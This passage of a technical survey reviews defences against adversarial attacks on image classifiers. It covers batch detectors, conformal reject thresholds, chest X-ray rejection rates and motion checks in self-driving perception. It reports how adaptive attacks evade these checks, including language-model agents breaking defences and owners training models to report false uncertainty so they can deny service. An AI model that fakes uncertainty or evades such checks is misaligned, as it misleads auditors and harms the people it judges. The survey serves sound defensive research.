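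*USAD* does not fit the audit at all, because it judges batches of images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, collect a batch of recent inputs and test whether it differs from a set of clean reference images in two ways. One statistic compares how widely the features spread within each set. If $V$ is the average similarity of an image's features to themselves minus the average similarity between different images, the statistic is

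$$\big(V_{\text{reference}} - V_{\text{batch}}\big)^2.$$

The other adds random noise to each image several times, records how its features vary, and compares these patterns between the two sets. The system combines the statistics and flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

The test flagged every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images attacked with ordinary projected gradient descent at 4 levels. When the attack was also optimised to lower the combined statistic, the test still flagged 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. These results are much better than those of any single-image detector under an adaptive attack. They do not conflict with Tramèr's theorem, which requires a decision on each input.

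The test is weaker when a batch mixes clean images with attacked ones. It flagged 90.0% of 50-image batches when 20 images were attacked, but 35.0% when only ten were. The spread statistic alone flagged 77.8% of the batches with ten attacked images, but it was much easier to evade when the attacker targeted it. As the attacked share approaches zero, the chance of a flag falls towards the false alarm rate, so an attacker who needs only one wrong answer can hide the attacked image among ordinary traffic. A flag also applies to the whole batch, so someone still has to find the attacked images, and a harmless change in the kind of images coming in can trigger one too. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a monitoring layer that alerts people or switches on other defences.

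### Letting AI agents attack the defences

Tramèr's arithmetic can cast doubt on a claim, but proving that a defence fails takes a successful attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can produce such attacks without help. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions within a standard budget (8 levels for colour photographs). A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

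To find defences, they searched 612,495 papers, almost all of those posted to the preprint server arXiv over ten years, and chose 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run, even after a few hours of work. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and they added 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course.

The best agent in the preprint of March 2025 broke 21% of the 51 research defences. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for several agents combined. Opus 4 broke 79% of the course exercises, and the combined agents broke 87%. Success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on research code. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises, almost as many as Opus 4, but only 13% of the research defences.

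The preprint shows where agents get stuck. They had to run the defence, make it differentiable to compute gradients, take a single gradient step and then repeat the step many times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that it does not have. Many defences therefore survived because their code was awkward to work with, so their survival is not evidence that they are robust.

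A perfect score may be impossible, because a classifier with 93% accuracy on clean images and a true accuracy of 71% under attack would rightly never count as broken. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, and the models could have seen those papers in training, although giving an agent the relevant paper did not help it much.

These scores are from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so they are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now. Even then, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the preprint, so designers of a new detector can afford to run several agents against it before they publish. If an agent finds images within the perturbation budget that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong, that version of the detector has failed. Anyone can check the images without having to trust the agent's reasoning. If the agent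 finds nothing, the designers have learned little until they know why it stopped. The attack on deep neural rejection also seemed to fail, until Pintor and colleagues noticed that it had never converged.

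## Setting a rejection threshold with a statistical guarantee

Most designers in the earlier sections chose their thresholds by trial on held-out data. Conformal prediction also uses held-out data, but it adds a proof about how often the system will be wrong on new inputs. The proof holds for any network and any data distribution, as long as the new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. Attacked inputs come from a different source, so the guarantee fails for them unless the designer makes the threshold stricter.

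### From calibration scores to a threshold

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turned conformal prediction into a reject rule for two classes. The designer sets aside a calibration set of $m$ labelled examples that the network did not train on, and scores each one by how badly its true label fits. A simple score is one minus the probability that the network gives the true label, so a label with probability 0.9 has a score of 0.1.

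For a new input $x$, the system tries each possible label $y$ in turn and compares its score $s(x,y)$ with the calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

$$p(y) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge s(x,y)\} + 1}{m+1}$$

A label's p-value is small if few calibration examples fitted their labels as badly as the input fits this one. The answer set contains every label with a p-value above $\alpha$, the miss rate the designer allows. The system answers if the set contains exactly one label, and otherwise rejects the input.

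Suppose there are 19 calibration images, and their five highest scores are 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30. If $\alpha$ is 5%, a label enters the set only if its p-value is above 1/20, which means at least one calibration score must be as high as the label's score. The cut-off is therefore the highest calibration score, 0.85, and a label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.15. When the network's confidence is above 0.85, only one label qualifies and the system answers. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the cut-off drops to the second-highest score, 0.70, and each further 5 percentage points lowers it by one more score. The table applies these cut-offs to 1,000 imaginary new images.

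| Allowed miss rate $\alpha$ | Probability a label needs | One label (accepted) | Two labels | No label | Estimated error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 680 | 320 | 0 | 7.4% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 850 | 150 | 0 | 11.8% |
| 15% | 0.45 | 975 | 25 | 0 | 15.4% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 930 | 0 | 70 | 14.0% |
| 25% | 0.70 | 850 | 0 | 150 | 11.8% |

The last column is higher than $\alpha$ in the first three rows because $\alpha$ is a share of all inputs, including rejected ones. With two classes, a set with both labels never misses the true one, and an empty set always does. All the other misses are wrong answers that the system accepted, so

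$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one label}) = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{no label})}{P(\text{one label})}.$$

For $\alpha$ = 5%, this gives 50 errors in 680 answers. For $\alpha$ = 20%, it gives $200 - 70 = 130$ errors in 930 answers. The calculation uses only counts of answer sets, so an operator can estimate the error rate for every $\alpha$ before learning any true labels. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that the estimate becomes noisy for large $\alpha$, when the system accepts few answers.

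Raising $\alpha$ at first reduces the rejection rate and increases the error rate. Rejections then increase again, because even the better label falls short of the required probability. Two values of $\alpha$ can therefore give the same rejection rate. In this example they also give the same error rate, but on real data the error rates can differ, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recommend the smaller $\alpha$. Some rejection rates are impossible to achieve. On a dataset about which chemicals biodegrade, their nearest-neighbour predictor gave a single label to at most about 40% of cases, so the system always rejected at least about 60%.

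They call two-label sets ambiguity rejections and empty sets novelty rejections. Whether an empty set indicates a novel input depends on the score. If the score is one minus the probability, an empty set means only that the network's confidence is low, and a photograph of a shoe classified with 0.99 confidence still passes. The chemical experiment instead used the distance to the nearest example with the same label, which can detect an input unlike all the training data.

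### What the guarantee covers

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally probable. The score of the new input's true label is therefore equally likely to rank in any of the 20 places. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest, so when $\alpha$ is 5%, the answer set misses the true label at most 5% of the time.

A small calibration set limits how low $\alpha$ can go. With $m$ calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so 19 examples are too few to exclude any label if $\alpha$ is below 5%. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples.

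The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn, and an unlucky one can have a higher miss rate. To be sure of a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$, the designer should run the procedure with the stricter value

$$\tilde\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For $\alpha$ = 10% and $\delta$ = 5%, this is 4.5% with 500 calibration examples and 8.8% with 10,000. With 19 it is negative, so no such promise is possible. (The paper also uses $\tilde\alpha$ in its limit on the error among accepted answers, which appears to be a slip, since the proof supports only the larger $\alpha$.)

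With more than two classes, a set of several labels can also miss the true one, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the error among accepted answers. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest splitting such a problem into several two-class problems, each comparing one class with all the others.

### How an attack breaks the guarantee

An attacker raises the score of the true label, so its place in the ranking is no longer random. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated a CIFAR-10 classifier so that its answer sets would contain the true label 90% of the time (90% coverage). Coverage was about 90% on clean images but fell to about 30% on attacked ones.

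This cannot be detected from the estimated error rate. In the example with 1,000 images and $\alpha$ = 5%, suppose an attacker alters the 320 images that had two labels so that each keeps only the wrong one. Every image now has a single label, so the estimate falls from 7.4% to 5%, while the true error rate rises to 37%.

Other changes to the input can do similar damage. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested language models under group pressure by showing them a unanimous wrong answer. Coverage fell below the 90% target to 61% for Qwen, about 72% for Llama and about 74% for Mistral, even though each model was calibrated separately. Only Gemma stayed near 90%. The calibration questions did not include the group pressure, so they did not represent the test conditions.

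### Making the threshold robust

Gendler and colleagues repair the guarantee by raising the cut-off by $M$, an upper bound on how much any change within the budget $\varepsilon$ can raise a label's score. If the true label's score was below the old cut-off on the clean image, it is below the new cut-off on the attacked one. The answer set therefore contains the true label at least as often as before, whatever method the attacker used.

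For an ordinary deep network, nobody knows a useful value of $M$. Randomised smoothing provides one by averaging the score over many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. If the noise is large compared with the attack, the noisy copies of the clean image and of the attacked image overlap heavily, so their averages cannot differ much. Gendler and colleagues defined the smoothed score as

$$\tilde s(x,y) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{v}[\,s(x+v,\,y)\,]\big), \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

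Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An attack with an $L_2$ length of at most $\varepsilon$ can raise this score by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, the cut-off rises by 0.5. If the average probability required for a label to enter the set was 0.20, it falls to 0.09, so the set includes more labels.

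The first version did not account for the sampling error that arises because a real system estimates the average from a limited number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng corrected for this error in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), and found that the corrected method returned every possible label. They made the label sets smaller again with a new score and special training, but the early methods still needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to around 200 by using a quantile of the noisy scores instead of their average.

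Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy. They add noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then run the ordinary procedure with a stricter miss rate. Suppose the answer set contains the true label for a share $\beta$ of the possible noise draws. An attack within the budget cannot push this share below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - \varepsilon/\sigma)$. This lower limit is a convex function of $\beta$, so it also holds when $\beta$ is an average over images. To keep coverage of $1-\alpha$ under attack, the designer therefore calibrates for a clean coverage of

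$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big).$$

The table gives this value for 90% coverage under attack with $\sigma$ = 0.5 and also the size of the answer sets that Zargarbashi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

| $L_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ | Clean coverage required | Average number of labels, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.3 |
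| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10 |

The jump to ten labels probably comes from the small calibration set. The last row allows a clean miss rate of only 0.27%, which requires about 370 calibration images, but each run used only about 205.

With these set sizes, a system that accepts only single labels would reject many inputs. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.06 (far less than one brightness level per pixel), only 13.9% of the answer sets had at most one label, so the system would reject at least 86% of images. The stricter calibration can't explain most of these rejections, because it raised the clean target only from 90% to 91.9%. The added noise and the thousand classes must account for many of them.

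With a network that removes the noise and then classifies the image, processing 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds with one noisy copy of each and 71 minutes with 128 copies, and the answer sets were of similar size. But the single-copy guarantee holds only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can defeat it, so the system must draw fresh noise after it receives the image. The single-copy answer sets also vary more from one draw to the next.

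The same method extends to other kinds of error. In street scenes, Zargarbashi and colleagues marked every region that might contain a pedestrian, aiming to miss at most 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians occupied 1.6% of the average image. The ordinary method marked 18.9% of the image, and the robust version marked 25.2% at a budget of 0.06.

Another way to find $M$ is to compute limits on the network's output directly. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses software that proves such limits, and *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) builds networks whose outputs can change only slowly as the input changes. Neither requires many noisy copies, but their budgets are around 0.02 instead of 0.25. Zargarbashi and colleagues got smaller answer sets than either at those smaller budgets. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*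 (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation, with guarantees that hold on average.

If the attacker can change only some features of the input, the designer may be able to avoid these limits. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies this idea to network traffic by computing the score from a representation that the attacker's permitted changes do not affect, so the ordinary guarantee still holds exactly. Ignoring what the attacker controls presumably discards some useful information.

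Robust coverage of 90% means the system accepts a wrong answer on at most 10% of all inputs. It does not limit the error rate among accepted answers, because an attacker can force the system to reject answers that would have been correct. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the answer set as large as possible. Coverage guarantees don't protect against this attack, since a set with every label always contains the right one.

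### Guarantees for any test input

All these repairs assume a perturbation budget, but real attackers may not stay within one. For example, spammers have evaded filters for explicit images by covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to submit any inputs, but its method needs a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before rejecting any.

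Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier $h$ from some family of classifiers and then works as follows:

1. It looks for another classifier $c$ in the family that agrees with $h$ on all the training data but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
2. If they disagree on more than a set share $\gamma$ of the test batch, it rejects every input on which they disagree and returns to the first step.
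3. Otherwise it stops, and $h$ answers the inputs that remain.

Each round rejects more than a share $\gamma$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\gamma$ rounds. The proof assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the family. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\gamma$ of the batch, the true rule would be a suitable $c$, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and untouched test inputs come from the same distribution, so it will rarely reject them either.

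With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, both the share of accepted wrong answers and the share of false rejections are, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The number $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For $d = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta$ = 5%, the limit is 5.9%. A large network may have a VC dimension in the millions. For $d$ = 1 million, the limit stays above 100% until there are more than 50 million training examples, so the theorem is mainly of theoretical interest for such networks. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, in general, no algorithm can have a much better dependence on $d/n$. If the best classifier in the family has an error rate of $\eta$, the best possible guarantee is on the order of $\sqrt\eta$, which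 is much larger than $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small.

The batch is essential because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it thousands of times. A test that judges inputs one by one will accept every copy if it accepts the first. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack in an experiment with handwritten letters. They used a version of the algorithm that needs no labels, and most of the inputs it rejected were the repeated mistakes. Someone who needs an answer at once cannot wait for a batch, but an operator could run the test at the end of each day to find accepted mistakes.

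The theorem does not limit the total number of rejections, since the system should reject nearly everything if nearly every input is an attack. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) defines errors similarly for a system that uses many samples to decide which of two distributions produced them, while an attacker may replace some of the samples. Abstaining counts as an error only if there was no attacker. The system chooses a distribution if the samples look close enough to it, and abstains if they look like neither.

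### Choosing the threshold in use

An operator can choose $\alpha$ to meet an error target, stay within a review budget or minimise total cost. In the example with 1,000 images, an operator with an error target of 10% would choose $\alpha$ = 5%, which sends 320 images to reviewers. If the reviewers can handle only 200, the operator would choose $\alpha$ = 10%, which gives 150 rejections and an error rate of 11.8%. Under Chow's cost rule, if a rejection costs a tenth as much as an error, the total costs for the first three rows are 82, 115 and 152.5, so 5% is best. If a rejection costs 0.35 times as much as an error, the totals are 162, 152.5 and 158.75, and 10% becomes the best choice.

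The cost method handles both goals at once, but someone has to set the penalty for a rejection. In *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025) preferred a confidence threshold, partly to avoid modelling that penalty. They also removed the hardest examples from the training data to raise the network's confidence on easy cases, but warned that this can discard rare cases that matter to doctors.

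A single threshold can treat classes very differently. If a disease affects 2% of patients, a system can miss it in all of them and still have 98% coverage overall. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe a version of conformal prediction that compares each label only with calibration examples of the same class, so the guarantee holds for each class separately. This version needs more data, because a 1% miss rate now requires 99 examples of every class. For the disease above, that means labelling about 5,000 randomly chosen patients. The error rate among accepted answers is also harder to estimate by class, because the operator doesn't know the true class of an input with an empty answer set. For groups that the operator can observe, such as age bands, counting the answer sets still works.

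Thresholds also go out of date as the data change. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recalibrate in batches, adding each batch's true labels to the data once they are known. Gendler and colleagues describe earlier methods for other kinds of drift. One adjusts the threshold as each new label arrives to keep long-run coverage on target. Others reweight the calibration data when the mix of inputs or classes changes. These methods require the operator to get reliable labels or estimate the change, which is difficult when an attacker causes it.

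Recalibration also gives an attacker a new target, the calibration set. In the example with 19 calibration images, adding one attacked image with a score of 0.99 raises the confidence required at $\alpha$ = 5% from 0.85 to 0.99, even if its label is correct. Larger calibration sets are less sensitive to a single image. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a defence by Scholten and Günnemann that trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions, which limits the influence of any one corrupted example. Even without tampering, recalibration can be biased if the labelled examples come only from rejected cases, because those are harder than ordinary inputs.

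### Rejection rates on chest X-rays

Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, measured the downsides of rejection on medical images without any attack. Their network gives a separate probability for each of four findings. The system rejects a prediction if its entropy is too high, meaning the probability is too close to 0.5. They chose the thresholds on held-out images to maximise the AUC for each finding on the accepted predictions, while rejecting at most 25% of predictions by default.

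The table gives the rejection rate for each finding in three public datasets, with the AUC before and after rejection in brackets.

| Finding | PadChest | NIH ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 15.5% (77.2 → 78.1) | 25.2% (68.7 → 70.9) | 2.9% (82.7 → 83.2) |
| Fluid around the lungs | 36.0% (89.0 → 88.6) | 45.7% (80.9 → 78.6) | 3.0% (90.7 → 91.1) |
| Fluid in the lungs | 15.0% (75.6 → 78.8) | 29.4% (69.1 → 67.9) | 0.9% (75.2 → 75.4) |
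| Consolidation | 25.1% (80.7 → 80.9) | 43.0% (73.3 → 68.0) | 1.7% (82.9 → 83.0) |

The rates range from 0.9% to 45.7%, and half of them exceed the 25% limit. Different thresholds explain part of this variation. Most thresholds on MIMIC-CXR were 0.69, which rejects only probabilities between about 0.46 and 0.54. The lowest threshold, 0.58, rejects probabilities between about 0.27 and 0.73.

Rejection lowered the AUC in four of the twelve cases. The worst case was consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) in the NIH data, where the AUC fell by more than five points even though the system rejected 43% of predictions. Aperstein and colleagues attribute the poor NIH results to differences between the datasets.

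They also compared thresholds on entropy with a rule based on confidence intervals, and reported an average AUC of 0.83 for entropy, up from 0.79 without rejection. But their four figures for entropy average only 0.80, so the improvement may be much smaller than reported. A hospital would need to measure the rejection rate and the benefit on its own patients.

### Finding the attacks among the rejections

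Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, ten of them attacks, and catches nine. If its false rejection rate is 1% and it would otherwise classify all the clean inputs correctly, it also rejects about 10,000 of those. The chance that a rejected input is an attack is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 10{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}100}.$$

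A rejection is still evidence of an attack, because it raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 90 in 100,000. But if each review takes a minute, finding the nine attacks takes about 167 hours of review a day. With so many false alarms, reviewers may stop looking closely.

Reducing the false rejection rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms. If the system still caught the same nine attacks, one rejection in 12 would be an attack, but it would probably catch fewer because a looser threshold lets more attacks through. A conformal threshold at that rate would also need at least 9,999 calibration examples. At the original false rejection rate, one rejection in 12 would be an attack if the attacker sent a thousand inputs instead of ten and the system caught 900. The same arithmetic applies to filters on chatbot traffic.

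When attacks are this rare, it makes sense to run rejected inputs through a second test that takes more compute before anyone reviews them. The two tests need to make different mistakes on clean inputs. If the second test also passes 99% of clean inputs and its errors are independent of the first test's errors, only about 100 false alarms remain. Tests that rely on the same network's uncertainty are unlikely to have independent errors.

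### When the owner plants the uncertainty

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator wants the system to answer whenever it safely can. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, showed that a model's owner can train it to report false uncertainty on chosen inputs while its accuracy stays high. A lender, for example, could make a model unsure about applicants from one district and then decline to serve them, claiming that the model could not decide. Someone who checked only the accuracy of the model's predictions would find nothing wrong. Obadinma and colleagues showed that an outside attacker can also lower a model's confidence, but the owner can build the low confidence into the model without altering any loan application.

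Rabanser's defence starts by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. If the model is right about 95% of applicants from the district but its average confidence is 60%, its confidence is much lower than its accuracy justifies. The audit needs reference data from the affected group, because an average over all applicants could hide the difference.

The owner could also pass the audit with one model and use another on customers. Rabanser therefore combines the audit with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the owner prove a calculation was correct without revealing the model's weights. The auditor can then check that the reported confidence came from the model the owner committed to using.

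## Checking a vehicle's detections against motion and context

A self-driving car records the same objects over many frames and measures its own speed, so it can check a label against more than a single image. Suppose its software labels an object ahead as a person, but the object stays a few metres in front while the car travels at 40 miles per hour. The label must be wrong, even if the pixels closely resemble a person.

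Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built a detector called PercepGuard on this idea. It tests only whether outputs are plausible. Unlike the likelihood tests of generative classifiers, it doesn't use pixels, so it works the same way whether the attacker used a sticker, a screen or a beam of light.

### From a track to a class

Perception software usually runs an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a frame and labels it, and then a tracker, which links the boxes that belong to the same object. Each object then has a class $c$ and a track $b_1, \dots, b_N$, where $b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i)$ gives the centre, height and width of the box in frame $i$. PercepGuard predicts the class again from the track alone and compares this prediction with $c$.

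An object's track helps show whether it is a person or a car. Boxes around people are tall and narrow and mostly towards the sides of the picture, while boxes around cars are wider and near the centre. A car that starts in the centre tends to stay there over the next five frames. A pedestrian who starts there tends to drift to the right as the camera approaches, at least in American data, where the nearer pavement is on the right.

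PercepGuard learns these patterns with a recurrent network, which processes one box at a time and keeps a running summary $g$ of the track:

$$g_i = R_\theta(b_i,\, g_{i-1}), \qquad c' = \arg\max_k\, C_k(g_N)$$

Here $C_k$ is the probability that a final layer assigns to class $k$. Once the track has enough frames, the system raises an alarm if $c' \ne c$. This standard version has no rejection threshold to choose.

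Five frames were enough for good accuracy. Man and colleagues give the delay as 0.17 seconds, which assumes a camera with 30 frames per second. But the videos in both of their datasets had five frames per second, so the network needed a full second of video, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 metres. Five frames may not be enough at 30 frames per second, because objects move much less between frames.

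The basic version can be fooled when one car follows another. The car in front hardly moves in the picture, just like a person standing in front of a stationary camera. An attacker who makes the car's box tall and narrow can therefore get both the detector and PercepGuard to label the car as a person. Man and colleagues fixed this by adding the vehicle's own velocity and the object's relative velocity to each $b_i$. An object that keeps its distance from a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour is then no longer a plausible pedestrian.

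### Attacks that take the track into account

Man and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and of PercepGuard. The attacker could change pixels by any amount, but only inside a patch on the target vehicle, as if a screen were attached to it. They excluded attackers who could edit the digital video or break into the car's internal network. The attack looked for a sequence of changes $\Delta$ that minimised

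$$\|\Delta\| + 100\, L_{\text{label}} + 100\, L_{\text{track}}.$$

The second term falls as the detector becomes more confident that the car is a person, and the third falls as PercepGuard becomes more confident of this. Attackers who did not know about PercepGuard left out the third term.

The PercepGuard tests used real driving videos from the BDD100K dataset, with five classes of object, and simulated videos from the driving simulator CARLA, with three. Only the simulated videos included the velocities. Patch sizes are in pixels, for a 416 by 416 image. The last column gives the wrong labels that PercepGuard accepted, as a share of all attacked objects.

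| Data and attack | Patch | Detector fooled | Caught by PercepGuard | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, unaware of PercepGuard | 60 × 60 | 92.9% | 100% | 0% |
| BDD100K, adaptive | 20 × 20 | 73.3% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| BDD100K, adaptive | 60 × 60 | 87.6% | 85.7% | 12.6% |
| CARLA with velocities, adaptive, camera only | 60 × 60 | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, with false lidar readings | 60 × 60 | 89.9% | 97.9% | 1.9% |
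| The same, with false speed readings | 60 × 60 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| The same, with both | 60 × 60 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 24.8% |

The PercepGuard paper's summary gives a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 99% against adaptive attacks, but these figures come from different datasets. PercepGuard had a 5% false positive rate on BDD100K, where it caught as few as 86% of adaptive attacks. It caught 99% on CARLA, where its false positive rate was 8%.

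Man and colleagues credit the velocities for the rise from 86% to 99%, but the dataset and the number of classes changed at the same time, which may explain part of the gain. The last rows of the table are better evidence, because they compare attacks on the same system. Falsifying the car's own speed helped the attacker far more than falsifying the lidar, the laser scanner that supplied the relative velocity. PercepGuard can partly infer relative velocity from how fast the box grows or shrinks.

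PercepGuard's detection rate also depended on how much of the image the attacker could change. When the attacker could change everything except the sky, as with a very powerful projector, PercepGuard caught only 42% of attacks on BDD100K. It still caught 97% on CARLA, where it had the true velocities. An attacker who can change that much of the image can shift the bounding boxes themselves, and without a speed reading PercepGuard has little evidence that the boxes are wrong.

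In the physical tests, Man and colleagues drove one vehicle behind another and either displayed images on a 40-inch monitor at the back of the leading vehicle or projected them onto that vehicle from the one behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, hence its reported 96% average. Both misses involved ordinary pictures of people shown on the monitor while the vehicles moved at 2 miles per hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

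PercepGuard caught all the attacks with optimised patches, but these were a mild test. The patches fooled the object detector in only 20% to 52% of attempts, and they were the same size as the smallest patch in the simulations, which rarely evaded PercepGuard. Man and colleagues estimated that the largest simulated patch would need a 120-inch outdoor display costing about $40,000.

### Combining several physical cues

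Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, argued that box movements alone are too easy to misread. (They are a different group from the one that tested how far images lie from a decision boundary.) Their system first estimates a three-dimensional box for each object, then collects four kinds of evidence:

- The size of the box, compared with the sizes of known objects in each class.
- The surface texture in eight small regions, since metal and clothing look different close up.
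- The object's behaviour over time, such as turning or changing lanes.
- Its interactions with other road users, such as a car yielding to a cyclist.

The system treats the scene as a graph, with a node for each object and an edge between objects that interact. It gives each possible set of labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ a score,

$$\sum_k\Big[\sum_{f} p(y_k \mid f) + w_1(y_k)\sum_{b} p_b(k)\Big] + \sum_{(k,j)} w_2(y_k, y_j),$$

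and chooses the set with the highest total. Here $f$ runs over the size and texture measurements, and $p_b(k)$ is the probability that object $k$ is showing behaviour $b$, one of those typical of class $y_k$. The last sum covers the interacting pairs. Training sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the chosen label differs from the detector's, the system reports an attack and proposes its own label as a correction.

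An attacker now has to change enough of this evidence, over several frames, to make both systems choose the same wrong label. The attacker can't control some of it. Even if a patch makes a car look like a person, the driver behind will still follow it at the usual distance for a car. But the size and speed estimates come from another neural network that uses the same camera images, so they are less independent than they seem.

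On two public driving datasets and a simulated one, PhySense detected more than 99% of wrong labels and corrected at least 98%. The false rejection rate was about 5% on two datasets and zero on the third. Removing the size cue reduced the share of corrected labels from 98% to 70%, and removing any one of the other three reduced it to between 83% and 89%.

Yu and colleagues also tested PercepGuard, which detected 95.9% of the attacks but had a false rejection rate of 23.3%, far above the 5% its designers had reported. It often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles, partly because the detector sometimes lost an attacked object for a few frames. The object then seemed to jump, and PercepGuard overestimated its speed.

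In adaptive tests against PhySense, 12% of the attacks aimed at its texture and behaviour measurements got past it at least once, as did 7% of those aimed at its final output. A third attack, on a shortcut that carries labels over from earlier frames, never succeeded. Parts of PhySense have no gradient, so Yu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which mutates candidate patches and keeps the best. The search was slow and sometimes got stuck. They accept that an attacker with more time could do better, so the 12% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the real risk.

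### Fitting a car to the laser points

PercepGuard and PhySense both check whether an object has the right label. A detector can also produce a ghost detection, a box where there is no such object. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) tested whether each proposed car stood on the ground and was shaped like a car.

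The object detector they checked uses only a camera. Their test adds lidar points and a second image network that outlines objects, and it gives each proposed box an energy, which is zero for a perfect fit:

$$E = \alpha_0 E_{\text{outline}} + \alpha_1 E_{\text{shape}} + \alpha_2 E_{\text{height}} + \alpha_3 E_{\text{tilt}}$$

$E_{\text{shape}}$ measures how far the lidar points lie from the surface of a model car, and $E_{\text{outline}}$ compares the model's silhouette with the outline in the image. If the centre of the box is at height $z$, the box is $h$ tall and the ground there is at height $g$, then

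$$E_{\text{height}} = \Big(z - \frac{h}{2} - g\Big)^2.$$

A box floating 1 metre above the road has a height energy of 1. The tilt energy is $(1-\cos\varphi)^2$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the box's vertical axis and a line perpendicular to the ground.

The system first discards boxes with too much height or tilt energy. For the rest, it adjusts the model car's position, orientation and shape to minimise the total energy, with most of the weight on the lidar points. It then repeats the fit with weights that enforce contact with the ground. This second fit is meant for cases such as a truck labelled as a car. A car shape may fit some of the truck's lidar points if it can move freely, but the fit gets worse once its wheels have to touch the road. The system rejects the box if the final shape energy is above 0.5.

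Vivekanandan and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 using artificial data, which they made by shifting correct boxes at random and lifting some off the ground. The threshold is loose for the first two tests. If it applies to each energy separately, neither test rejects a box until it floats 0.7 metres above the road or tilts by 73 degrees.

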